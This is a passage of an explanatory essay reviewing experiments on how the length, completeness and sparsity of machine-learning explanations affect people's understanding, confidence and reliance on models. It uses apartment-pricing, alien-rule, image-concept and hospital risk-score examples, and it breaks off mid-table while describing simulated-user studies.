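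In the recall tasks, people can no longer see the items when they answer. A list of ten contributions stays on the screen, so a nurse who forgets the lactate figure can look at it again. Memory still matters when a reader has to combine several lines, for instance to judge whether three mild abnormalities together outweigh a severe one, but how much it matters depends on the reader's task as well as the length of the list. Experienced readers also group items into chunks. A nurse may see fast breathing and low oxygen saturation as one problem, so a limit of four chunks would not mean a limit of four lines. To find out whether longer explanations confuse people, researchers have to test people on explanations rather than rely on recall tasks.

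### Predicting what a model will do

One such test is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, the first two of which used this test. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data and recruited members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

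The participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, its monthly maintenance fee and its distance from the subway. Some people worked with a model that used only two of these facts:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Other participants used a model that kept these three numbers and added coefficients for the other six facts. Half of each group could see the coefficients, and the other half saw only the model's prediction. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices. With one exception, described below, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

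In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual, and the model overpriced both. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. Both experiments also had a group with no model.

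The table gives the main differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much participants varied. The figures are approximate conversions of the test statistics that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published.

| Comparison | Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two visible coefficients against the other three presentations | Error in guessing the model's prediction | 0.88 lower | 0.98 lower |
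| Eight visible coefficients against the other three | Error in guessing the model's prediction | 0.58 higher | 0.68 higher |
| Eight visible coefficients against the other three | Error in estimating the real price | 0.20 higher | 0.45 higher |
| Eight visible coefficients against the other three | Distance from the model's prediction, ordinary apartments | 0.17 larger | 0.23 larger |
| Two visible coefficients against eight hidden ones | Distance from the model's prediction, ordinary apartments | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) |
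| Visible coefficients against hidden ones | Distance from the model's prediction, three-bathroom apartment | 0.19 smaller | 0.34 smaller |

People who saw two coefficients were much better at predicting the model's output. The effect size was 0.88, which means that a randomly chosen person from this group would beat a randomly chosen person from the other groups roughly 73% of the time. In a pilot for a later experiment, people with the two-coefficient display also gave first estimates closer to the model's prediction before seeing that prediction. They had probably learned from earlier examples how much a bathroom adds to the price and started to use that amount in their own estimates.

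People who saw eight coefficients had everything they needed to calculate the prediction, but they did worst of the four groups and also made the largest errors in estimating real prices. The researchers noticed this pattern only when they went back to the data, so it is weaker evidence than a result they had predicted, although it appeared in both experiments. Length may not be the only cause. The total number of rooms had a negative coefficient in the eight-feature model because it overlapped with bedrooms and bathrooms, and some people may have found that confusing or taken it for a mistake.

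These results are stronger evidence for using models with few features than for shortening the explanations of larger models. The explanations of the two-feature and eight-feature models were both complete, since each showed all of the model's coefficients. Nobody was shown only the two largest terms of the eight-feature model.

### Which kinds of length slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied different ways an explanation can be complicated. They used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, and wrote them about invented aliens so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. In one version the rules described an alien's food preferences, and in the other, which drugs would treat its symptoms. Participants either worked out what the rules recommended, checked a recommendation against the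 rules, or decided whether changing one fact would make a recommendation right or wrong.

The researchers varied the number of rules from two to ten and the number of terms in each rule's conclusion from two to five. In separate experiments, they varied how often the relevant facts appeared in the rules and how many new concepts the reader had to handle. A new concept is an intermediate idea that other rules then use. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study with only the checking task, gives an example. One rule is that an alien is "sad" if it is raining at the weekend, and another is about what sad aliens eat.

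New concepts increased response times the most, by about 20 seconds over the range tested, while extra length added about 10 seconds. The longer report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), gives increases of about six seconds for each new concept, one for each extra rule, and two for each extra term in the conclusions. The effect of length was statistically clear in only one of the two alien settings. Repeating the same facts in several rules made little difference.

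None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but this does not show that complexity is harmless. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think any difficulty therefore led to slower answers rather than more mistakes. In pilot studies with a time limit, accuracy was much lower. The researchers also excluded people who failed the practice questions and a few who answered very slowly, leaving 367 of the 900 they recruited. The results therefore describe people who could already follow rules of this kind.

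People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a separate line defined a name for a condition, such as "weekend and raining", than when the rules repeated the condition in full. The researchers had expected the opposite. A familiar name saves memory because the reader already knows what it stands for, but the reader has to learn a new one first, and looking up its definition adds a step. A nurse would probably not have this difficulty with "breathing" as a single heading for respiratory rate and oxygen saturation, but might with a heading such as "instability index".

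### When the reader has to find the items

Image classifiers raise a different problem, because their inputs are pixels and an explanation has to use something people can recognise. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied explanations that add up the contributions of visual concepts. One example explains the prediction "bedroom" with 37 concepts, from +4.2 for a bed to −0.1 for a flower. Methods at the time used sets of hundreds of concepts, or even more than a thousand.

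They recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively. For each image, they ticked the concepts they could see, and the software used their ticks to calculate scores for four possible scenes. The fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each scene. All participants then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted.

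| Explanation | Median time per image | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images only | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

The accuracy figures for the three concept groups assume that people choose the scene with the highest score. When shown 32 concepts rather than 8, people took almost three times as long and were worse at recognising concepts, but accuracy hardly changed. People shown example images did nearly as well in less time.

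Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts, based on the fall in recognition and participants' stated preferences. The prediction test showed no sign of a sudden drop at 32, the largest number it included. The test also removed the main advantage of longer explanations, closer agreement with the model, because it used only images for which the explanation, with every concept correctly labelled, gave the same answer as the model. A short explanation was therefore not penalized for often disagreeing with the model on other images.

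In this experiment, participants had to find each extra item in a picture. Readers of a list of contributions to a patient's risk score don't have to search this way, because the software has already read the respiratory rate and calculated its effect.

### Noticing when a model is wrong

A person who can predict a model's output may still be unable to tell when the model is wrong. The pricing experiments tested this with two unusual apartments at the end. The first was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million, and the eight-feature model priced it lower, at about $1.1 million, which is the exception mentioned above. The second was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which both models priced at about $1.5 million. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number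 of bedrooms.

People who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated prediction for the three-bathroom apartment than people who did not, even though that coefficient gave them a chance to spot the problem. The effect was small in the first experiment, at 0.19 standard deviations, and larger in the second, at 0.34. For the two-bathroom apartment, neither experiment found a significant difference between the visible and hidden models in how closely people followed the prediction. People who had no model estimated that apartment's price better than people who had one.

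On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by copying the model's prediction than by adjusting it. People who saw a model's two coefficients did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than people who saw predictions from a model with eight hidden coefficients, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to. The shortest explanation made the model much easier to predict but did not improve how people used it.

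The third experiment, with 999 participants in the analysis, changed the order of events. People estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far they moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and revises the estimate to $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5, because they moved halfway to the prediction. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between people who saw two coefficients and people who saw a prediction from eight hidden coefficients. This time, seeing the coefficients also did not make people worse at correcting the two unusual prices.

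The change has two plausible explanations. People who had already looked at each apartment on its own may have noticed the strange number of bathrooms before the coefficients could distract them. Alternatively, the earlier result may have come from anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen, and those who knew the coefficients had guessed high.

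The fourth experiment tested these explanations on 800 people. It used only the two-feature model and left out the guessing step, to remove that source of anchoring. It also included an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a message in red saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, visible coefficients again kept people closer to the model's excessive prices, by about 0.37 standard deviations for one apartment and 0.35 for the other. With the message, the difference was zero for the first and 0.16 for the second, which was not statistically significant. The message also improved estimates overall, by about a third of a standard deviation.

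The harm remained when people made no guesses, so anchoring on their own guesses cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers attribute the harm to information overload, which is surprising for a display with two coefficients and a constant. The experiment is equally consistent with a visible formula drawing people's attention to the arithmetic and away from the apartment. If that is what happened, cutting a ten-line explanation to three would not necessarily solve the problem. A warning that one of the patient's readings is very unusual might help more, even though it would make the display slightly longer.

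### Describing how a system works

Kulesza and colleagues, whose music recommender study gave this discussion the terms "completeness" and "soundness", found that people often learned more from fuller explanations. The study examined how well people's mental models, meaning their understanding of how something works, matched the real system. The recommender first found listeners with similar tastes and took artists from their collections. It then used 100 decision trees, which are branching sets of yes-or-no tests, to choose songs by those artists.

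Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it. The explanations came in four versions. The most complete ones showed all 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence in each song and a flow chart of the whole process. The least complete showed only five listeners and left out the confidence and the flow chart. The soundest explanations described the 100 decision trees the system actually used, while less sound ones replaced them with a single tree or a single test on one feature, such as loudness.

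The researchers subtracted each person's incorrect statements about the system from the correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Three of the four highest scores came from the group whose explanations were both the most complete and the most sound. Most of the group given a medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected that version to strike the best balance. People in the two groups with the most complete explanations mentioned an average of 5.5 features that the system used and 4.6 that it did not. In the other two groups, the averages were 4.3 and 6.3.

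A score based on correct statements favours people who are given more to talk about. But those with fuller explanations also mentioned fewer false features, so the scoring probably doesn't fully account for the result. Each group had only four or five people, though, so the result is at most suggestive.

Some of the extra detail didn't help. Only two participants mentioned the confidence figures. Participants given the soundest explanations spent a lot of time on the complicated sheet about the trees, and looked at the flow chart less often if they had one. They also expressed more than twice as much uncertainty or need for further detail as the others. Those who had the sheet about the trees but little other information formed some of the worst mental models. The flow chart was more useful. Few people consulted it, but half of those who did went on to describe the process correctly, a higher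 share than for any other sheet.

People also did not always take in a complete list. Every group had a full list of the features available to the recommender, yet every participant at some point assumed that it used a feature not on the list, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One person read the list several times and still asked whether the system considered the lyrics.

These experiments date from 2013 to 2022. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) extends the question to explanations of the data a model learned from. It measured how well people could criticise what they had read. Detailed explanations shown all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than summaries did. People who could open the detail in stages took in much more of it and reported about the same mental effort as those with summaries. As in the recommender study, the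 benefit of extra information depended on whether people used it.

### Why the results differ

Lage and colleagues noted that the apartment and music studies conflicted, and said it was unclear whether the conflict came from the idea of interpretability, the models, the tasks or the subject matter. Much of it probably comes from the tasks. Participants predicting an apartment's price needed a few numbers and a calculation, and every additional coefficient made the calculation longer. Those describing a music recommender needed to know its parts, and they couldn't learn about a part from a short explanation that left it out.

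The studies also differed in how much time and attention people gave. The music sessions lasted up to two hours, and a researcher asked questions after every song. The Mechanical Turk participants in the pricing experiments earned a flat fee, so anyone who finished quickly earned more per hour. The alien experiments suggest that people with enough time spend a few more seconds on a longer explanation and still answer correctly, but start to make mistakes under a time limit.

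The items also required very different amounts of work, which a count of items doesn't show. A reader has to multiply and add coefficients and find visual concepts in a picture, but can often skip a rule after seeing that it does not apply. An extra rule added about one second in the alien study, while 24 extra concepts added almost 29 seconds in the image study. Neither figure gives a safe maximum for the number of lines in a patient's risk explanation, where a reader may be able to take in "temperature, −0.2" at a glance.

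Readers' prior knowledge may also change the result. The alien experiments deliberately removed it, and the others mostly tested the public. A doctor does not have to learn what lactate is, and may recognise several lines as a familiar pattern. But the numbers beside an odd reading could distract a doctor from it just as easily. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that experts, and people working in medicine, might behave differently from their participants.

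A study's relevance to truncated explanations depends most on whether its longer and shorter explanations described the same system. In the apartment experiments, the number of coefficients changed with the model. In the alien experiments, longer explanations contained more rules to follow. The image study varied the length of explanations for a single classifier, but its choice of images hid the disadvantage of leaving concepts out. The music study comes closest to comparing three lines of a patient's score with all ten, because some participants received only part of the explanation that others received in full. The participants who received only part understood the system less well, but the recommender's mistakes had minor consequences, at worst a song they disliked, and the comparison involved only 17 people.

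## How length affects preference, confidence and reliance on a model

People can like an explanation, feel surer after reading it, or change how often they follow the model's advice without understanding the model any better. A nurse might find ten lines about the invented patient more satisfying than three, trust the 50% risk more and see the patient sooner, yet be no better at telling when a score is wrong. Researchers measure these effects separately, using ratings for liking, stated probabilities for confidence, and decisions for reliance.

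### Preferences for simple and complex causes

Much of the evidence that people like simple explanations comes from psychology experiments about causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to imagine they were doctors on an alien planet. Their patient had sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused one of them. When students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

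That choice may have been sensible, because having two diseases at once is usually less likely than having one. To test this, Lombrozo told another 144 students how common each disease was, using eight different sets of numbers. In the most extreme set, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If those two diseases occur independently, about 504 aliens have both, ten times as many as have the single disease. Over a third of the students who saw these numbers still chose the single disease. Overall, students took the numbers into account, but they answered as if the single disease had started out about four times as likely as the pair. The preference largely disappeared in a later experiment, where Lombrozo made it clear that two diseases were more probable. She also found that people who chose a simple but unlikely explanation sometimes then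 overestimated how common its cause was.

Other experiments have found that people prefer complex explanations. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) reports that people in more natural settings find complex explanations more satisfying, and want more complex explanations for more complex events. For example, people tend to prefer answers that give several causes when they read about everyday questions, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. Each extra cause may make the outcome seem more inevitable. Woodcock and colleagues add that laboratory studies have mostly tested students or people screened for literacy, whereas one in seven people in the UK would struggle to read a medicine label.

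Liquin and Lombrozo partly reconciled these results by varying how the causes were related to the effects. Their 544 participants preferred simplicity most strongly when choosing between one cause and two for two independent effects, as in Treda's case. The preference was modest when two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and it reversed when either of the two causes would have been enough by itself.

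Simplicity also depends on which causes are counted. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes node simplicity, which depends on how many causes an explanation contains, from root simplicity, which depends on how many of those causes are left unexplained. A doctor who attributes fast breathing to low oxygen, and low oxygen to pneumonia, has named two causes but left only the pneumonia unexplained. Adding a line that explains another therefore need not reduce an explanation's root simplicity.

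None of this is a strong argument for truncating a model's explanation. Treda's possible diseases are competing accounts of what happened, and a doctor has to choose between them. But the three-line and ten-line lists for the hospital patient are both correct, and the longer list includes the shorter one, so someone can prefer one disease to two and still want to see all ten contributions.

### Longer and shorter rules

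Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested preferences on explanations more like those that software produces. They distinguish comprehensibility, measured by how few mistakes people make when applying a model, from plausibility, or how likely people are to accept it. A model that always predicts the most common outcome is perfectly comprehensible, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

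They paid 258 online workers to compare 158 pairs of rules that a computer had learned from data. Each pair had a short rule and a long one that applied to a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classed a mushroom as edible by its smell alone, and the long one used its gills, stalk, ring and spores. The workers made 1,002 judgements of which rule was more plausible. The table gives the correlation between extra length and preference, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive number means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

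| Subject | Rule pairs | Correlation | Correlation among new workers tested on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 0.05 (not significant) | – |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 (not significant) | – |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People preferred longer rules in two of the four subjects and did not prefer short rules in any. Part of the preference for longer rules may have come from misunderstanding the word "and". In everyday English, "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in both groups, but in a rule it means only people who are both friends and colleagues. Someone who reads a rule the everyday way may think that each extra condition makes it apply to more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with workers who had correctly answered questions about the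 logical meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms.

The added questions also changed who took part. The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for the city rules and from 13% to 44% for the mushroom rules. The second group was therefore more carefully selected as well as better informed, and either difference could explain the change. The mushroom result, the strongest of the four, is based on only ten pairs of rules.

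Another experiment, on the film rules, suggests a different way a long rule can seem better than it is. Workers learned how many films matched each rule and what share of them the rule classified correctly. Their preferences correlated with the share (0.24) but not significantly with the number of films (−0.08). One rule classified 52% of 995 films correctly, and a longer one 53% of 55 films. With so few films, the longer rule's one-point advantage means almost nothing. Adding conditions often raises the share in this way, because a narrower rule can fit its few cases more closely.

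Readers' knowledge may also affect which length they prefer. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models of different sizes. The students found larger models more comprehensible when the subject was labour relations, which the researchers expected them to know about, and smaller ones more comprehensible when it was contact lenses. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite a 2013 review in which Freitas objected to using size as the only measure of interpretability. Size does not measure content, and a very compact description can be hard to use. Their example is route directions to take every left turn except onto certain roads, including highways with prime numbers.

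### Confidence without better judgement

Longer explanations can make people more confident in an answer even if the extra text doesn't help them judge it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers chose the questions from academic tests and trivia collections so that the models would often be wrong.

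The researchers varied the confidence expressed in each explanation ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and the length of its justification (long, short or none). Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Explanations with no justification had about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

People were most confident after a long explanation and least confident after a bare statement. The data were 25 times as likely if confidence differed between long and short explanations as if it did not. But the longer text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the chance that a person was more confident in the correct one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, compared with 50% for guessing. The data favoured no difference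 between the 54% and 57% figures by about four to one.

Suppose that 70 of a hospital model's 100 alerts are correct. A nurse estimates that each alert has a 70% chance of being correct when she sees a short explanation, and an 80% chance when she sees a long one. The longer explanations make her overconfident without helping her pick out the 30 false alerts.

The figures of 54% and 57% are low partly because the researchers assigned the words "sure" and "not sure" without regard to the model's real confidence. In the cases where the wording happened to match that confidence, people who read those few words told right answers from wrong ones better than people who read the models' longer, ordinary explanations.

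The results apply to brevity, not to sparsity or completeness. For the academic questions, the researchers took a model's most probable answer and then prompted the model to explain it. A longer explanation gave a fuller argument for the answer but did not necessarily cover more of the model's computation. A list of ten true contributions differs because some of its items, such as blood pressure, count against the alert.

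Research on persuasion suggests that length raises confidence because people treat length itself as a sign of more or better reasons. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) discuss this idea in *Effects of Feature-Based Explanation and Its Output Modality on User Satisfaction*, a study of restaurant recommendations. A reader could then gain confidence from a list without weighing any of its items. Zhang and colleagues also note that a long message can overload people, who may then skip parts of it.

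*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared different kinds of help for people checking whether claims were true. People given both retrieved text and a model's explanation were more confident than those given only the explanation, whether their judgements were right or wrong. Average confidence in wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People given only the retrieved text were also more confident than those given only an explanation, so the amount of material may not be the cause.

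### Noticing what an explanation leaves out

Truncation matters less if readers know that something is missing and don't guess what it is. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people recognise the limits of an explanation. They showed 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little about machine learning, four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of disease:

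- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of how one person's prediction would change with two of the features
- a counterfactual
- the complete model, as either a formula or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation confirmed or contradicted one statement but gave them no way to check the other. For instance, the bar chart showed how much a model relied on body mass index and insulin, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk. The correct answer to a statement that higher values raised the predicted risk was therefore "cannot infer".

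People judged the checkable statements correctly 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the complete model. They did much worse on the statements they could not check. The best result was 39%, for the counterfactual, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was correct for four.

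Those who drew an unsupported conclusion from the bar chart or the complete model were also more confident than those who realised they couldn't draw one. Participants who did well on the checkable statements were no better at recognising what was missing.

People rated the map and the bar chart as easier to understand than the other explanations, but they over-interpreted these two most often. They were least satisfied with the amount of detail in the counterfactual, yet they recognised its limits best. Perhaps people are more likely to notice that something is missing when an explanation looks thin than when it is a tidy chart.

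Xuan and colleagues changed the form and content of the explanations as well as the amount of information, so their results can't isolate the effect of length. But people misread the bar chart even though it covered every feature, because it left out the direction of each effect. Readers of a truncated list could likewise assume that the missing features played no part.

### Confidence and following the advice

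In the experiments with academic questions, Steyvers and colleagues also asked people to choose an answer themselves after seeing the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. This figure combines explanations of every length, so it doesn't show whether longer ones made people follow the model more often.

It also does not show over-reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and agreeing with the model was usually their best option. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Agreeing more often could therefore have improved their results. To detect over-reliance, researchers must separately examine cases where the model is wrong, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartments that the model overpriced.

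When the wording matched the model's real confidence, people recognised doubtful answers more often but did not answer more questions correctly, probably because they had no better answer to offer. A nurse who doubts a risk score can, for example, examine the patient or repeat a blood test, so the same improvement in judgement might have more effect on a ward.

### What preference ratings can show

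Ratings can depend more on what a reader already knows than on the explanation. Woodcock and colleagues showed 750 healthy people a video of a chatbot that asked about symptoms and diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less familiar inflammation of arteries in the head. The chatbot either gave no explanation or supported its diagnosis with a list of the inputs that had influenced it, a counterfactual, or an appeal to social proof (what other people do or believe). The researchers measured how much people trusted the explanation.

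The kind of explanation made no significant difference to trust for migraine (p = 0.65) and only a marginal one for temporal arteritis (p = 0.09). Trust differed significantly between the two diseases when people were given the list of inputs, social proof or no explanation. Woodcock and colleagues conclude that explanations matter more when people know less about the disease, but the marginal result only weakly supports this.

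One recommendation is that symptom checkers address the other diseases a user may have in mind. Someone with a headache who expected to hear "migraine" but was told "temporal arteritis" may want to know why the chatbot ruled out migraine. A list of the inputs that pointed to temporal arteritis could leave that person unsatisfied however long it was, and a low rating would not show whether the list was too short or answered the wrong question.

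Complaints about an explanation's length are useful if researchers ask about the reasons. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected decision-tree rules as too short and preferred explanations that showed a weight for every attribute. Designers can use such responses to learn what information readers find lacking and to predict whether people will accept a system at all.

A favourable rating is harder to interpret, because people cannot object to an omission they do not know about. Someone who sees only respiratory rate, lactate and oxygen saturation may call the list clear and sufficient, but might change their mind if they learned that the number of blood tests also raised the score. Ratings would be more informative if people saw both the shorter and longer lists before choosing between them. Researchers would still have to test whether the preferred list helped people notice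 a wrong score.

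## Why the right length depends on what the reader has to do

The same model decision can call for a long or a short explanation, depending on who reads it and why. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of a bank that uses a model to assess loan applications. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, and may care only about the most influential factors. A compliance officer has to find out whether the model used a legally prohibited attribute, such as sex or race, and may need to see every factor, however small.

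Suppose the bank lends only to people whose estimated probability of repaying is at least 80%. Suppose also that the average applicant has log-odds of 2.5, which is a probability of 92%, and that seven features move one applicant's estimate away from that starting point.

| Feature | Contribution (log-odds) | Probability of repaying without this contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | −0.8 | 85% |
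| Missed payments in the past year | −0.6 | 83% |
| Time in current job | −0.3 | 78% |
| Savings | +0.3 | 66% |
| Size of the loan | −0.2 | 76% |
| Age of oldest bank account | +0.1 | 70% |
| Sex | −0.04 | 73% |

Together the contributions lower the log-odds to 0.96, a probability of 72%, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant needs only the top two lines, because bringing the debt down to the average would be enough to get the loan, and so would a clean payment record. Bringing any other single feature to the average would not be enough.

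The compliance officer needs only the last line, which gives the contribution of sex. Sex lowers this applicant's probability by less than one percentage point and did not cause the refusal. But it would lower another applicant's probability from 80.2% to 79.6%, and that person would be refused the loan because of it. A list of the six largest contributions covers 98% of the total, ignoring signs, so it is almost complete by that measure, but it leaves out sex.

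If the officer knows which feature to check, a single line such as "sex, −0.04" would be enough. A full list is necessary when nobody knows in advance which feature will be a problem, as with the number of blood tests in the hospital model. Even the full seven-line list describes only one application. Nofshin and colleagues point out that general statements have the opposite weakness. Knowing that a model rarely uses sex does not help someone judge whether it did so in a particular case.

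### What people say they need for different purposes

Liao, Zhang and colleagues compared six purposes, or usage contexts, for which people read explanations in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022). They surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers, and 32 people on Mechanical Turk who owned financial assets. Participants rated how important 12 criteria were for each purpose, from 1 to 5. The second group skipped one purpose, model improvement, because few of them had ever built a model.

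The researchers defined completeness as covering everything the AI uses to make its recommendations, or as helping the reader understand many recommendations. They defined compactness as giving only the necessary information and not overwhelming the reader.

| Purpose | Completeness, experts | Completeness, end-users | Compactness, experts | Compactness, end-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a model | 4.37 | 4.19 | 3.03 | 2.62 |
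| Learning about a subject | 4.00 | 4.09 | 3.60 | 3.59 |
| Adjusting how a system behaves | 3.80 | 3.72 | 3.31 | 2.78 |
| Improving a model | 3.67 | – | 3.42 | – |
| Assessing what a system can do | 3.23 | 3.69 | 4.00 | 3.12 |
| Deciding a case | 3.11 | 3.59 | 3.31 | 2.84 |

When Liao and colleagues combined the two groups, the score for completeness fell from 4.28 for auditing to 3.34 for deciding a case, which they call decision support. The score for compactness rose only from 2.84 to 3.09, and it still came last of the 12 criteria. The ratings suggest that people deciding a case need completeness less than auditors do, but not that they particularly want a short explanation.

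For decision support, participants most wanted to know how certain the model was (4.31) and where the explanation might not hold (4.24). Faithfulness (4.22) and ease of understanding (4.07) came next. A line for "seven other factors" would show where a shortened list is incomplete, but adding more lines would not show how certain the model is.

Some experts explained their ratings. One wrote that completeness matters more "when I need an understanding of the whole system", which is seldom needed to decide about one person. Another thought that someone adjusting a system could cope with a harder explanation, because "the user has time to stop and think for a while".

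For decision support, experts rated compactness slightly above completeness, while end-users rated completeness three quarters of a point above compactness. If the difference is real, people who study explanations favour shorter ones than the people who would use them. But Liao and colleagues found no significant sign that the difference between the groups' ratings depended on the purpose, although the ratings did differ when averaged over all purposes. The groups also had different applications in mind. Every end-user was imagining software that gives personal investment advice, while the experts were mostly imagining other applications.

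The ratings are also harder to interpret because the definition of completeness combines two qualities. An auditor who rates completeness highly might want to see every feature behind one decision or to learn something that applies to many decisions. A ten-line explanation of the output for one patient would meet only the first need.

### Whether medicine is a special case

In the expert survey, Liao and colleagues randomly assigned each expert to one of five applications: medical diagnosis, loan decisions, hiring, personal investment, or predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. The purpose of the explanation changed which criteria the experts considered important (p = 0.038). The application had no significant effect, either on the ratings as a whole (p = 0.371) or on how they varied between criteria and purposes. This is some evidence against the idea that doctors need fuller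 explanations than bankers because mistakes in medicine can kill people.

The survey is weak evidence that the applications are alike. With 35 experts and five applications, only about seven people considered medical diagnosis, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also chose only applications that involve serious decisions. A comparison of medical diagnosis with film recommendations might have come out differently. The effect of purpose is only moderately well supported. Liao and colleagues print the same test statistic for it as for another effect, so one of the two is probably a misprint.

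The survey also did not set out to recruit doctors or nurses. Its medical ratings are AI specialists' opinions about what clinicians would need, so interviews with clinicians are better evidence of what clinicians want. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that opinions may not match how people behave when they use an explanation.

Even so, the results are a reason to ask what a clinician is doing before concluding that medicine needs long explanations. People in one hospital may read the same risk score for different purposes. The nurse uses it to choose whom to see first, the auditor uses it to check the model, and a doctor doing research may use it to learn which signs precede deterioration. Both groups in the survey rated completeness at 4 or more for this last purpose.

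### Testing explanations on three tasks

Nofshin and colleagues measured how well people performed instead of asking what they wanted. They studied three tasks:

- forbidden features, in which people decide whether a model used a feature that it should not have used
- counterfactual simulation, in which people decide whether the output would rise or fall after a change to one feature
- forward simulation, as in the apartment-price experiments

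The first resembles the compliance officer's job and the second resembles the refused applicant's problem. Each participant saw one of four kinds of feature attribution. The "faithful" kind was as accurate as possible for the individual case, with no limit on length. The "sparse" kind had only two non-zero numbers. The "robust" kind gave the same numbers for every case, and the fourth was both sparse and robust.

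Testing every kind of explanation on every task would take many participants, so the researchers began with simulated users, which were small decision trees that learned each task from ten examples. One version could add up all the contributions in an explanation, while another could add up only the two largest, to represent a person with little time or patience. They ran 18 combinations of task, model and simulated user, then chose four for a study with people.

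The researchers recruited 287 people online and analysed the 156 who passed a comprehension check. The participants judged the health of invented aliens, and the explanations appeared as advice from an "alien researcher", with no mention of AI. Each person practised on 10 cases and then answered 30 questions. Each group had 7 to 13 members, with a median of 10.

| Task | What the simulated users predicted | What all the participants did |
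|---|---|---|
| Forbidden features | Faithful explanations work best | They did best with faithful explanations |
| Counterfactual simulation | Robust explanations work best | Robust explanations were significantly better only than sparse ones |
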